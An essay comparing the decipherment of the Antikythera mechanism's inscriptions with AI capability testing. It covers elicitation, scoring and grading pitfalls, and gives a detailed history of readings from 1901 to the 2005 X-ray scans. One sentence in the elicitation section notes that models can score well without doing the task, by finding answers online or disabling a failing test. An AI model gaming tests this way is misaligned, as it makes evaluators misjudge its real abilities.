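# The Antikythera inscriptions and the case for re-testing what AI models can do

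## What the Antikythera mechanism is and what an AI capability evaluation measures

The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek astronomical device, a set of hand-driven bronze gears in a wooden case. It was made in the Hellenistic world no later than the early first century BC, and sank with a ship off Antikythera, a small island between Crete and the Peloponnese, around 70 to 50 BC. Sponge divers brought up the remains at the start of the twentieth century, and the National Archaeological Museum in Athens now keeps 82 fragments. Many carry tiny Greek lettering, much of which scholars could not read until 2005, when a research team X-rayed the fragments from many angles and photographed their surfaces under changing light. Scholars have been producing new and corrected readings from those images ever since.

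That history is relevant to whether one evaluation can establish everything an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. People who test AI models also examine an object whose contents they cannot simply look up, and their tools also keep improving. Evidence is needed to determine whether the similarity goes any further.

### The device and its text

Allen, Ambrisco and colleagues, in *General Preface to the Inscriptions*, estimate that the case was roughly 330 mm tall, 180 mm wide and a little over 80 mm deep, about the size of a large shoebox stood on end. About four and two-thirds turns of a knob or crank on the right side moved the largest gear through one solar year. On the front, pointers for the Sun, the Moon, the date and the five planets known in antiquity moved around a scale of the zodiac and a ring of Egyptian months. The back had two large spiral dials. The upper one counted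 the 235 lunar months of a 19-year calendar cycle, and the lower one followed a 223-month eclipse cycle, with abbreviated signs marking the months when an eclipse was possible. A smaller dial tracked Greek athletic games.

The letters are capitals between about 1.2 and 3.0 mm high. Some label the dials, and others form long texts on the plates around the dials and on two detached cover plates. These texts list the first and last appearances of stars, give notes on eclipses, and describe how the planets move and what the displays are. The description of the displays is the closest thing the device has to a manual. Scholars have used words and numbers from these texts to fill gaps that the broken gears left in reconstructions of the machine, so a new reading can change what they think the device did.

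Impacts bent and crushed the plates, seawater corroded the bronze until almost no free metal remained, a hard crust formed over the surfaces, and neighbouring parts stuck together with writing on the inside. More than half of each of the longer inscriptions is missing, which Allen and colleagues call an irreparable loss. Scanning has added several thousand characters from the surviving part, but it cannot recover the missing text. From the outside, a crust with text under it and a crust with none may look alike. Similarly, a tester who watches a model fail may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test did not bring it out.

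### One evaluation, step by step

A language model is a program that produces text, and its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can yet work out everything a model can do from its weights, so evaluators give it tasks and score the results.

FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is one example. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the procedure. Each task is one problem, which the evaluator sends to the model with a prompt, the written instructions. In the prompt, the evaluator tells the model that it may reason at length, run code using a tool (the programming language Python), and submit an answer when it is confident. The model has a budget, a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It submits its answer as a small Python function,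 and a grader checks the value the function returns. The score is the share of problems answered correctly.

Each of these choices can change the score. For example, Epoch AI sets a token budget and warns the model in the prompt that the conversation ends at the limit, even if it has submitted nothing. A model that runs out of tokens one step from the answer gets the same zero as a model that never had an idea of how to solve the problem. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a single score doesn't show how much computation the evaluators let the model use, and reports that raising the limit changes the measured result.

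The software around the model also affects the score. For longer jobs, evaluators place the model inside a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states that a test of an "agent" is a test of the scaffold and the model working together.

Grading can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure. An audit of another benchmark found tasks that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, although the grader looked for it in one particular place. Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task before the model when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts. This advice suits a developer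 who is debugging a test, but it would be a poor general rule because some tasks really are beyond a given model.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes automated benchmarks of this sort as "a common measurement instrument" and adds that consistent practices for them are only beginning to emerge. The word "instrument" is useful if it covers everything the evaluator supplies: the prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and grader. An evaluation pass is one round of testing on a fixed set of tasks, with all of these held fixed.

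### Capability, elicitation and latent capability

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, whether or not it does so by default. The claim "this model can solve the problem" is therefore incomplete without its conditions, such as "with Python, a million tokens and four attempts".

Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, using a scaffold, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computation would have.

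When evaluators do too little of this work, the result falls below what the model can do, which is called under-elicitation. A latent capability is one that the model already has but that tests have not yet shown. AISI also uses the word "latent" when it describes experiments that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities. Unlocking an ability reveals something that was already there, while enhancing it may add something new. If a model answers a factual question after it receives a web search tool, the answer comes partly from the web. Evaluators can settle most such cases by stating the conditions, in this case that the model has the capability with search and perhaps lacks it without.

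Elicitation can also push an estimate too high. If an evaluator keeps adjusting a prompt until it suits the particular problems in a test, the model will not repeat its score on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, warns of both overestimates and underestimates. It recommends tuning the prompts and settings on perhaps 70 to 80% of the problems and reporting the score only on the rest, which nobody has looked at during tuning. It also lists ways a model can score well without doing the task, such as finding the answers online or disabling a test that fails. Epigraphers have a similar worry, because accidental marks in an X-ray slice can look like deliberate engraving, and Allen and colleagues mention wishful thinking as a source of misreadings.

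### Three claims

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes a definition of a capability evaluation as a comprehensive assessment of a system's overall capabilities, including unplanned and dangerous ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a single benchmark score under a single protocol cannot fully characterise what a leading model can do. If that is right, no single testing pass could meet the definition.

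The blogger pazooter has already compared the mechanism to AI, on different grounds. *The Machine We Are Building* likens the two because each contains knowledge that people can use without understanding, and because few people know how to build either. That argument is about how knowledge gets lost, whereas the comparison between reading the inscriptions and testing a model is about examination. This second comparison combines three claims, and some could easily be true while others are false.

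The weakest claim is that one pass can miss a capability. A single well-documented case is enough to establish it, and small cases are easy to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 very hard problems, one through the ordinary web application and one on Epoch's own scaffold. The model solved six problems in each run and eight in all, so each run missed two that the other solved. Because the setup changed between the runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference was luck. But luck alone can have a large effect. A model that solves a certain problem on one attempt in twenty will fail a single-attempt test of it 95% of the time, and has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

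The claim that a later pass with better instruments usually finds more is a stronger one. A collection of striking successes cannot support it, because people write up the re-tests that found something and tend to forget those that did not. The evidence has to include re-tests that left the estimate unchanged and re-tests that lowered it. Even an unchanged estimate needs careful interpretation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* points out that when extra computation brings no improvement, either the computation does not help or the test's rules prevent the model from using it.

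The last claim, a practical one, is that re-testing should be routine. It could be false even if the other two are true, because later finds might be rare, small or not worth the expense. Their value depends on how people use the results. Developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to decide whether it can take over a task. Missing a capability could be dangerous when the decision is about release, but may only lead a business to hire someone it did not need. The mechanism offers little guidance here because it is one irreplaceable object that scholars can study for a century. Evaluators face a stream of new models and, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science acknowledges, often lack the resources to test even the current ones thoroughly.

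### What changed between two examinations

If a second examination finds more than the first, interpreting the difference requires knowing whether the object, the instrument or the analysis changed.

The most common source of confusion with AI is that the model being tested has changed. According to Anthropic, language models went from 40% to over 80% in a single year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. The two scores came from different models with different weights, so the later success is no evidence that the earlier models had a capability that testers missed. Similarly, a second, better-preserved mechanism from another wreck would be a welcome find, but it would not show what is hidden under the crust on the first.

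When the instrument changes, the model's weights stay the same but the prompt, tools, scaffold or budget differs. Such comparisons can reveal a latent capability, but clean ones are rarer than they seem. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath when prompted to use Python, while Epoch AI's own test found 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations, which are that OpenAI may have had a stronger scaffold, used more computation, or used a different selection of the problems. If the problems differed, part of the gap would come from the choice of questions. The government evaluators' guidance has a sensible rule for such cases. When the aim is to find out what a model can do, the prompt and settings can vary, but the scoring should stay the same.

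A new analysis can change a result even when the data stay the same. Epigraphers who studied the 2005 scans for years after the first publication in 2006 got longer and better texts from the same data. An evaluator can likewise regrade the stored record of a test. Regrading Opus 4.5's flight-booking answer would turn a failure into a success without running the model again. The choice of statistic can also change the reported result. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A report that switched from the first figure to the second would seem to show a large gain in ability, even though the agent was the same.

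In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test AI, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) draw part of this distinction. They separate using an old model, or a cheaper one from the same family as the best, from failing to report settings such as tools and reasoning modes. They argue that a capability claim without its settings is really a claim about a testing configuration. Their work also shows how hard the two problems are to separate in practice. In one illustration, they estimate how much of a top coding score a tester might keep without the best model, the scaffold, the tools and so on. They multiply the fractions kept after each loss and get about 12%. But four of the fractions come from comparisons in which the model changed too, as they acknowledge. The figure for the scaffold, 0.53, also includes the effect of a step down from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it doesn't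 show how much the scaffold alone contributed.

Two cases do not fit these distinctions neatly. One is further training used to elicit a capability. It alters the weights, so strictly it produces a different model, although the evaluator wants to learn about the original. Museum conservators did something comparable in about 1905 and again in 1953, when they separated fused pieces of the mechanism and cleaned off the crust. This changed the fragments but could not add letters, so any letters it revealed had been there all along. Training, however, can add skills, so a model that succeeds after a great deal of it may have learned the skill during that training.

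The other is a change that nobody intended. Some inscribed surfaces have crumbled since 1902, so epigraphers rely on old photographs of them. A company that runs an AI model for customers may compress it to save money, or misconfigure it, and still offer it under the same name. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore asks evaluators to record the version and provider, and to test a few problems first to check that the results roughly match published ones before trusting the rest.

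## What was read by eye, 1901 to 1974

Many popular accounts name the wrong discoverer and the wrong day for the discovery of the Antikythera mechanism. They say that the archaeologist Valerios Stais discovered it on 17 May 1902, when he saw a gear wheel in a lump of corroded bronze at the National Archaeological Museum. In *Historical Background and General Observations*, Jones reconstructs the events from Athenian newspapers, which covered the find almost daily. The newspapers used the Julian calendar, which was thirteen days behind the modern one, so 18 May 1902 in Athens was 31 May in London.

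### The slab and the gears

By the summer of 1901 the divers had raised the wreck's statues and were clearing smaller objects. On 24 July two newspapers reported a telegram from the site. According to *To Asty*, generally the most reliable newspaper on archaeology, the divers had found a single inscribed slab, and nobody could copy the letters on it. *Skrip* called the slab marble. But the museum has no inscribed stone from the wreck, and reporters in 1902 repeatedly called the pieces of the mechanism "slabs". Jones therefore thinks the telegram probably describes the mechanism, and that the *Skrip* reporter assumed an inscribed slab had to be marble. If he is right, people noticed the writing almost as soon as the object left the water, and the first attempt to read it failed.

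The newspaper reports of the telegram mention no gears, probably because nobody could see any. The three main pieces, Fragments A, B and C, seem to have come up as one slab, with faint mirror-image writing on one face, almost nothing on the other, and the gears inside. Price, the historian who later worked out how the pieces fit together, suggested that the slab split as it dried. Jones points out that a casual knock could also have split such fragile material. Nobody recorded the break. It is inferred mainly from how conspicuous the gears were in 1902, since people who handled the object the summer before would hardly have missed them if they had been exposed.

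A quarter of a century later, the naval officer Ioannis Theofanidis told a more dramatic story. He wrote that a petty officer loading the finds was about to throw the lump overboard when another officer, Periklis Rediadis, noticed metal sticking out of it and stopped him. Rediadis published several articles on the mechanism but never mentioned this. His ship was not at Antikythera when the slab came up, but it collected the summer's finds in early August, so if the incident happened at all, it happened then.

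The finds reached the port of Piraeus on 3 August 1901. Spyridon Stais, the minister of education, travelled with them. He was a former mathematics teacher who had negotiated the government's support for the salvage. He had left office by the following May, when he visited the museum with his wife and sister-in-law, probably on Saturday the 18th, about ten months after the telegram. Staff showed him a room of unidentified bronze scraps, which they were keeping in case some belonged to a broken statue. Among the scraps he saw two or three slabs with toothed wheels and mirror writing.

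Valerios Stais was Spyridon's cousin and the director of the museum, which helps explain the confusion. He never claimed the discovery, and in December 1902 he wrote in a newspaper that Spyridon, the former minister, had made it. Price credited Valerios in a magazine article in 1959, and a later writer called him Spyridon's young nephew, although he was 45 at the time and older than Spyridon. Jones (2018) explains in *Like Opening a Pyramid and Finding an Atomic Bomb* that Price named Spyridon in his 1974 book but dated the discovery to 17 May because he did not realise that the newspapers used the Julian calendar. The wrong date and the credit to Valerios have been repeated together ever since.

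It took ten months for someone to notice the gears, and more than a century to read the text and work out what the device did.

### Fewer than fifty letters

Scholars began to examine the pieces within days. On 22 May Adolf Wilhelm, a specialist in inscriptions at the Austrian Institute in Athens, and Ioannis Svoronos, director of the Numismatic Museum, spent several hours trying to read the mirror writing on Fragment B. They made out fewer than fifty letters. The crust still covered nearly everything else, and other inscribed surfaces faced inwards, where no one could read them.

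Those few letters included a reference to the Sun and probably one to Venus, which was enough for the scholars to conclude that the instrument was astronomical. They also agreed that the text gave instructions for using it, which was nearly right. Bitsakis and Jones (2016), in *The Back Cover Inscription*, compare the text to the caption of a picture, because it explains the visible parts to someone looking at the device and hardly any of what survives tells an operator what to do.

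The mirror writing is a cast of an engraved plate, with the letters raised and reversed. It formed in the sea, where a hard deposit, mostly less than a millimetre thick, built up against the plate. Most of the plate later fell away, leaving the cast on the fragments. The first investigators mistook the cast for the back of an engraved plate. Rediadis, who published a detailed description in 1903, also assumed that all the visible writing came from one plate. He arranged the pieces to fit that assumption, which put the gears on the outside of the machine and the dials on the inside. He took the device for a kind of astrolabe, an instrument for working out the positions of the Sun and stars. His transcription had more letters than the newspaper versions, but hardly any new intelligible words.

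At first, scholars were more interested in the age of the letters than in their meaning, because the age could help settle a dispute over the date of the shipwreck. Most archaeologists dated the wreck to the Hellenistic or early Roman period, but Svoronos had insisted for months that it belonged to the reign of Constantine, in the early fourth century AD. Wilhelm dated the letters to the first century BC. Svoronos, who had examined them with him, told reporters that their shapes were typical of the second or first century BC, but that the serifs, the small strokes at the ends of the lines, suggested a later date, perhaps even the second or third century AD. By 1903 he was arguing that the writing could be as late as AD 235 to 244. Coins and pottery have since shown that the ship sank about three centuries before then.

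Jones suspects that Svoronos let his theory about the ship bias his judgment of the letters. Inexperience could also explain that judgment, since most of the inscriptions he knew were on coins. The two explanations are hard to separate, but he conceded that the shapes looked early and then gave most weight to the one feature that suited his theory. His opponents also had a stake in the result. Valerios Stais published a careful study of the letter forms in 1905 with the aim of ruling out a late Roman date, which did turn out to be wrong.

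The German philologist Albert Rehm, a better-qualified reader who had worked as an epigrapher on excavations in Asia Minor, made a less obvious mistake of the same kind. In 1905 he was comfortable with a date in the late first century BC, after the ship had sunk. He had read the name of an Egyptian month on the front dial and assumed it belonged to the calendar as reformed under the emperor Augustus. But the month ring is removable so that the user could shift it against the zodiac, and only the older, unreformed calendar needed that. Rehm could not have known this, but his belief about the calendar still affected his opinion of the lettering. Competent epigraphers have since proposed dates from the late third century BC to the first century AD, so a reader's other beliefs can easily influence how they date the letter forms. They can similarly influence how a person grades an ambiguous answer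 from an AI model, which is a reason to fix the grading rules before seeing the answers.

### What cleaning revealed and destroyed

For most of the century, the only way to expose more text was to alter the fragments. The museum assigned them to the chemist Othon Rousopoulos at the end of May 1902, although he seems not to have started for many months. He usually treated bronze with zinc and hydrochloric acid, but this did not suit objects with almost no metal left in them. He used potassium cyanide on the mechanism instead, then protected the surfaces with lacquer. He also separated parts that had stuck together, which exposed new surfaces to clean. The work, which he called "a real test of patience and endurance", was difficult because the engraved surfaces had themselves turned into corrosion products, much like the crust he was trying to remove.

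His greatest success was Fragment 19, an oval piece of engraved plate about five centimetres by four that he removed from Fragment A. Most of its surface is in excellent condition, and Valerios Stais published a transcription in 1905. By luck, it contains the numbers 19, 76 and 223. The 19 and the 223 belong to the calendar and eclipse cycles on the back dials, and 76 years is four calendar cycles. According to Bitsakis and Jones, these numbers led researchers to the periods behind all the displays for the Sun and Moon.

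Price later used the 19 to interpret a train of gears. Nineteen years contain 235 lunar months, and a lunar month is the time the Moon takes to catch up with the Sun again. The Sun goes round the zodiac 19 times in those years, so the Moon goes round 235 + 19 = 254 times. Price identified gears that together multiply the yearly rotation by 254/19, the ratio needed to drive a Moon pointer.

The work on Fragment C had more mixed results. Removing several layers from its front uncovered part of the front dial and part of the star calendar, the list of stars' first and last appearances. But one of those layers was also an inscribed plate, and it came off in many small pieces. Museum technicians later reassembled about twenty of them into what is now Fragment G. *The Front Cover Inscription* (Anastasiou, Bitsakis and colleagues, 2016) describes its engraving as shallow and blurred everywhere,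 because of corrosion and perhaps early chemical cleaning. Jones thinks that the chemicals probably account for some of the indistinct lettering on the fragments, and that elsewhere bits of the inscribed surface came away with the crust. Nobody can measure the loss, because the crust hid those letters before the treatment that damaged them.

Jones still judges Rousopoulos largely successful, and without him the readers of the next fifty years would have had very little to work on. People who test AI models rarely face this trade-off because they can work on a copy.

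### Rehm's notebook and the years of neglect

Rehm saw the fragments in September 1905, soon after Rousopoulos had removed the layers from Fragment C. Besides the month name, he read several lines of the star calendar. He argued that the machine was a planetarium, a mechanical model of how the Sun, Moon and planets appear to move. This was a considerable advance on Rediadis's view that it was an astrolabe, and the texts on the two cover plates now strongly support Rehm's interpretation.

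Hardly anyone could use Rehm's work on the mechanism, because he wrote two essays about it and published neither. A colleague presented the second at a meeting in Athens in 1906. A few people learned the general idea from private letters and two books by another historian, but the details stayed among Rehm's papers. Price did not get access to the transcriptions until the 1960s.

In 1906 Rehm drew the outlines of ten small inscribed fragments in a notebook and copied the letters he could make out. Some of those letters have since broken off, and Anastasiou and colleagues used his copies to fill gaps in their edition. A 1918 photograph has served the same purpose for Fragment A.

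Interest lapsed after about 1910, although the museum kept some of the pieces on public display until shortly before the Second World War. Theofanidis was the only person to study them seriously in the 1920s and 1930s. He published a more accurate text of Fragment 19, probably with help from the epigrapher Vasileios Leonardos, and was apparently the first to explain the mirror writing correctly in print. A note on one of Rehm's photographs suggests that Rehm had understood it by 1905. Theofanidis's articles attracted little attention, and Jones finds them hard to follow and sometimes inaccurate. His drawings were also inexact.

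Theofanidis also noticed a mass of reversed letters on Fragment A and pronounced them "absolutely incapable of being read". They may have been unreadable in the condition he saw them, but much of that text became legible after Ioannis Bakoulis, the museum's head technician, cleaned the fragments again in 1953.

The later readers had cleaner surfaces than Theofanidis but less of the object to read. Between 1918 and the 1950s, roughly the lower half of the patch had come off Fragment A, and only one small piece of the missing part survives. Fragment C had also lost large parts of its star-calendar plates. Bitsakis and Jones (2016), in *The Front Dial and Parapegma Inscriptions*, think this breakage was accidental and probably happened when the museum moved its collections into emergency storage during the war.

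### Price and Stamires

Derek de Solla Price had trained as a physicist before he turned to the history of science. In August 1958, with a $460 grant from the American Philosophical Society, he spent ten days examining the fragments, which the museum kept in shallow boxes, some of them old cigar boxes. He had hoped to take X-rays, but the museum had neither the equipment nor enough electricity to run it. He therefore read the text with much the same means as Wilhelm had in 1902, though the surfaces were now cleaner.

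Price's contribution was mostly an argument about where the pieces belonged. He concluded that most of them were still very near their original positions, whereas Rediadis had thought the sea had almost completely destroyed the instrument, and Rehm had believed that almost all the gears and plates on Fragment A had moved out of position. Price placed Fragment B against the back of Fragment A, and Fragment C in front of Fragment A. Later research has confirmed both placements, although he changed his mind over the years about which way up Fragment C went. It is not clear how he worked out these placements, since cleaning had already removed much of the material where the surfaces once touched.

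Once Price knew the layout, he could sort the writing. Earlier readers had not known which scraps belonged together, such as whether the reversed letters on Fragment B and the normal letters on the back of Fragment A came from a single text. Using the positions, letter sizes and line spacing, Price distinguished four long inscriptions: the star calendar on the front, a text around the back dials, and one text on each of the two cover plates. Bitsakis and Jones attribute the improved readings that followed to both this arrangement and the 1953 cleaning, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

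Price knew little Greek. George Stamires, a Greek epigrapher who happened to be in Athens that summer, did most of the reading. Stamires left academic life in 1961 and lost touch with Price, who went on revising the texts and added readings from Rehm's papers. Some mistakes in the published version can hardly be Stamires's. Price's drawings of the zodiac scale, for instance, repeatedly give an impossible spelling of the Greek name for Libra.

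The full edition appeared in 1974 in Price's book *Gears from the Greeks*. By then the radiographer Haralambos Karakalos had X-rayed the fragments to find hidden gears, but his radiographs showed no lettering, so the texts in the book were still what people had read by eye. They were a substantial advance on earlier readings but still very incomplete in places. From the thirty most legible lines of Fragment G, Price printed fewer than two hundred letters, with few complete words. Allen and colleagues note that he conceded one could "read and understand more than a scattered word or two" in only two of the longer inscriptions.

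Price drew some very good inferences from this text. The lines of the star calendar begin with letters of the alphabet, and matching letters mark certain degrees on the zodiac scale. Price reasoned that a pointer for the Sun must have moved around that scale, so that when it reached a letter, the user could look up the event for that day. He also guessed correctly that the calendar occupied plates above and below the dial.

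Price also found things that were probably not there. He noticed a short groove beside the calendar ring and took it for a mark showing how the maker had originally set the ring. From this he calculated a date of 82 BC, later revised to 87 BC, and people still quote it. A crack runs along the groove, so it may not be a deliberate mark. Jones argues that even a deliberate mark would more naturally show the start of the Egyptian year than the start of the second month, which Price's calculation requires. That would point to a date of around 210 BC.

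As Price studied the machine, he came to believe it could do less than he had first thought. In his grant application he had called it a planetarium, as Rehm had, but by 1959 he had decided that it was a calculator for calendar and astronomical cycles. The planets appear to speed up, slow down and sometimes reverse, and he believed that gears of the kind he saw could produce only steady rotation. Yet one of the wheels has a slot in it, which Rediadis had noticed in 1903. Price, who had handled the object himself, took the slot for a trace of an ancient repair. It is actually part of a coupling that makes the Moon's pointer run faster and slower, and similar couplings could have reproduced the planets' uneven motion.

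### Pieces in the storerooms

Price also worked without some of the pieces. Fragment D, which Rediadis had described in 1903, apparently went missing after 1905 and turned up around 1972 to 1974. It holds a gear that still has no certain place in the machine. In 1976, two years after Price's edition, Petros Kalligas found Fragment E among pottery from the wreck in a basement storeroom. Mary Zafeiropoulou identified Fragment F in the bronze storeroom before the imaging survey of 2005. Rediadis had described only four pieces, and neither E nor F was among them, so they had probably lain among unsorted finds since the salvage. Later researchers can re-examine an object only if someone has kept it, and the same is true of an old AI model's weights.

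Fragment E would have been particularly useful to Price, who thought the two large dials on the back were sets of concentric rings. They are spirals, and a line of text on Fragment E refers to 235 divisions "in the entire spiral", though nobody published a transcription of that line until 2006. Kalligas sent Price photographs of the fragment in the year he found it, but Price did not return to his reconstruction.

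## What X-rays and surface imaging added, 1971 to 2016

Price wanted to X-ray the fragments in 1958 but could not. He got his first radiographs in 1971, and two more X-ray studies followed in 1990 and 2005. All three teams were mainly interested in the gears. The 2005 study also recovered more Greek text than all the earlier readers combined, which surprised the people who had planned it.

### Flat radiographs, 1971 and 1972

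An X-ray source fires electrons at a metal target, where they stop suddenly and give off X-rays. The rays travel in straight lines through the object to film or an electronic detector behind it. Thick or dense material absorbs more of them, so the picture is a shadow of everything in the beam's path. Karakalos, a nuclear physicist, made such pictures for Price in 1971 and 1972, using gamma rays as well as X-rays.

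X-rays revealed most of the mechanism's known gears. Only about a dozen are visible on the surface, as Freeth and Jones (2012) note in *The Cosmos in the Antikythera Mechanism*. Tony Freeth, in *The Antikythera Mechanism*, credits Charalambos and Emily Karakalos with identifying 30, hardly any of them complete. That is still the accepted number, with 27 gears in Fragment A and one each in Fragments B, C and D.

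The same pictures showed no writing. Ramsey (2012), who worked for the company that scanned the fragments in 2005, explains in *X-ray Tomography of the Antikythera Mechanism* that the main limitation of a flat radiograph is that everything along the line of sight overlaps. He adds that after several centimetres of bronze, so little radiation is left that one more millimetre of metal hardly changes the image. A letter on the mechanism may be little more than a millimetre high, and its groove is shallower still, so a flat radiograph was unlikely to show one. The blank result was therefore almost no evidence about whether the fragments contained hidden text.

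### One gear train and one tooth

Overlapping layers also made the gear teeth hard to count. According to the article *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, the counts can only be estimated because nearly all the gears are damaged. Price and Karakalos argued about several of them. The gear train that drives the Moon's pointer shows why the counts mattered.

When two gears mesh, equal numbers of teeth pass the point of contact on each. A gear with 64 teeth therefore turns a gear with 38 teeth 64/38 times for each turn of its own. *Price's Metonic Gear Train* gives the counts for the three pairs in the train. A 64-tooth gear, which turns once a year, drives one with 38 teeth. A 48-tooth gear on the same axle as the 38 drives one with 24, and a 127-tooth gear on that axle drives one with 32. Multiplying the three ratios gives the speed of the last gear:

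64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19 ≈ 13.37 turns a year

In 19 years the last gear turns 254 times, matching the Moon's circuits of the zodiac.

If the 127-tooth gear really had 128 teeth, the result would be 256/19, and the pointer would make 256 turns in 19 years, two too many. After one year it would be 2/19 of a circle ahead, or about 38 degrees, which is more than one sign of the zodiac. After four years and nine months it would be on the wrong side of the dial, next to the Sun when the real Moon was full.

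The two counts are hard to tell apart from the metal alone. Teeth are about 2.835 degrees apart on a 127-tooth gear and about 2.813 degrees apart on a 128-tooth gear. If half the rim survives, the two patterns differ by only half a tooth across it, and worn teeth or a badly placed centre can easily hide that difference. Astronomy gives a stronger reason to choose 127. Since 127 is prime and 254 is twice 127, an ordinary gear train can produce exactly 254/19 only if one of its gears has 127 teeth or a multiple of 127. Anyone who already believes that the machine follows the 19-year cycle will therefore prefer 127.

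That is a sensible inference, but a count chosen this way cannot serve as independent evidence for the cycle. Even so, Wright (2025), in *The Antikythera Mechanism as a Mechanical Artefact*, treats the ratio itself, 254 to 19, as certain, although he considers the restoration in which Price proposed it incorrect.

### Blurring all but one layer, 1990

In 1990 Michael Wright, then at the Science Museum in London, made new X-rays of the fragments with Allan Bromley and with H. Mangou of the Athens museum's department of physical and chemical research. They used stereographic radiographs and linear motion tomography to find how deep each part lay inside a fragment.

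In linear motion tomography, the object and the film move continuously during a single exposure. Their movements are matched so that each point in one chosen plane stays at the same place on the film, while points in front of or behind that plane blur. The method's weakness is that these blurred layers remain in the picture as a haze over the sharp one. To see a different layer, the operator has to make another exposure. Ramsey judges the technique worse than CT at separating layers, though he says it gives a fair amount of three-dimensional information.

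This time traces of lettering appeared, some of it on surfaces buried inside the fragments. The team could not read any of the buried lines, but they had established that writing was there and that X-rays could detect it. In their 1995 article they wrote that a refined version of the technique should succeed, and Allen and colleagues credit them with being the first to point out that tomography could reveal the hidden inscriptions.

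Some of the delay that followed was unrelated to the instrument. Bromley took most of the data to Australia for several years, and by 2005 the team had published only a small part of it. He and Wright had made limited attempts to read the letters and had invited an epigrapher to help, but that work seems never to have been finished, so it is hard to know how much text a patient reader could have made out in the 1990 films.

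### Eight tonnes of equipment in Athens

The 2005 campaign began in 2000, when Tony Freeth, then a film-maker in London, approached X-Tek Systems, a small family-owned maker of industrial X-ray machines. Its founder, Roger Hadland, worked out that the company's strongest source, at 225 kilovolts, could not penetrate such a large lump of corroded metal, and he rang Freeth to turn him down. According to Ramsey, Hadland expected the call to take five minutes, but after an hour he was determined to build a stronger source, which he could also sell to companies that inspect aircraft turbine blades. By the time the Greek authorities gave the researchers permission, he had six months left to build it.

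Nobody could be sure that the new 450-kilovolt source would be powerful enough. The company calculated that 120 mm of sound bronze would weaken its beam by a factor of 10³⁷, leaving nothing to detect, compared with 10⁷⁰ for the older source. The team was hoping, as Ramsey puts it, "for a lot of corrosion". The corrosion did help, because X-rays penetrate corroded bronze more easily than sound metal.

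The fragments were too fragile to travel, so the eight-tonne scanner went 2,500 km to Athens by lorry. The team had two and a half weeks at the museum, including installation. Only museum staff handled the fragments. They mounted Fragment A at an angle, which shortened the longest path the X-rays took through it, and packed the smallest pieces into polystyrene cylinders so that the operators could scan up to eight at once. The team collected more than 600 gigabytes of X-ray data.

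They scanned all 82 fragments, including some that may not belong to the mechanism. Mary Zafeiropoulou, the curator of the bronzes, had found 79 of them in a tray in the museum's stores. Jones reports that nobody knows who put the tray together, and that 25 of the numbered pieces in it had been unknown before 2005. So far only one of those 25, Fragment 9, has features that tie it to the mechanism.

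### How CT separates the layers

CT starts with a large number of ordinary radiographs. The fragment turns slowly on a turntable between the X-ray source and the detector, which records an image at regular intervals through one full rotation. In *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism*, Freeth, Jones and colleagues (2008) report between 1,492 and 2,957 images for each scan, each 2,048 pixels square.

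Each pixel records only the total absorption along one line through the fragment, so images from many angles are necessary. For example, a square block might be divided into four cells, two dense and two empty. If the dense cells are at the top left and bottom right, every row and every column contains one dense cell. The same is true if the dense cells are at the top right and bottom left, so the two blocks look identical from the side and from above. Their totals differ along a diagonal, which passes through two dense cells in one block and none in the other.

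Real fragments need far more views, because software must divide them into a very large number of small cells, called voxels. The software first filters each radiograph to counteract blurring. Then, for each voxel, it finds the pixel in every radiograph where that voxel's shadow fell and adds the pixel's value to the voxel. Where the material is dense, the contributions from all the angles reinforce one another, and elsewhere they largely cancel out. The result is a three-dimensional map of density. Ramsey gives 3,142 images as the best number for a block 1,000 voxels on each side.

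The sharpness of an X-ray image depends on the size of the spot the rays come from. A hand near a candle casts a large shadow, but the shadow's edge is crisp only if the flame is small. The spot in the 450-kilovolt source was about 50 microns across (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre). For smaller fragments, the team fitted a 225-kilovolt target with a 3-micron spot and placed the pieces closer to it. Allen and colleagues state that the equipment could penetrate 50 mm of solid steel and still show details of 25 microns.

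They put the resolution of the finished scans at 40 to 100 microns, while the 2008 paper gives 46 to 136. The sources do not explain the difference, but it matters little for reading. The smallest letters are 1.2 mm high, which is almost nine resolution steps even at 136 microns.

### Reading a bent page with flat slices

To read the lettering in a density map, a researcher uses software to take a flat slice through the map at any chosen angle and depth and display it as a grey image. The engraved letters appear dark because the material in their grooves is less dense than the surrounding plate.

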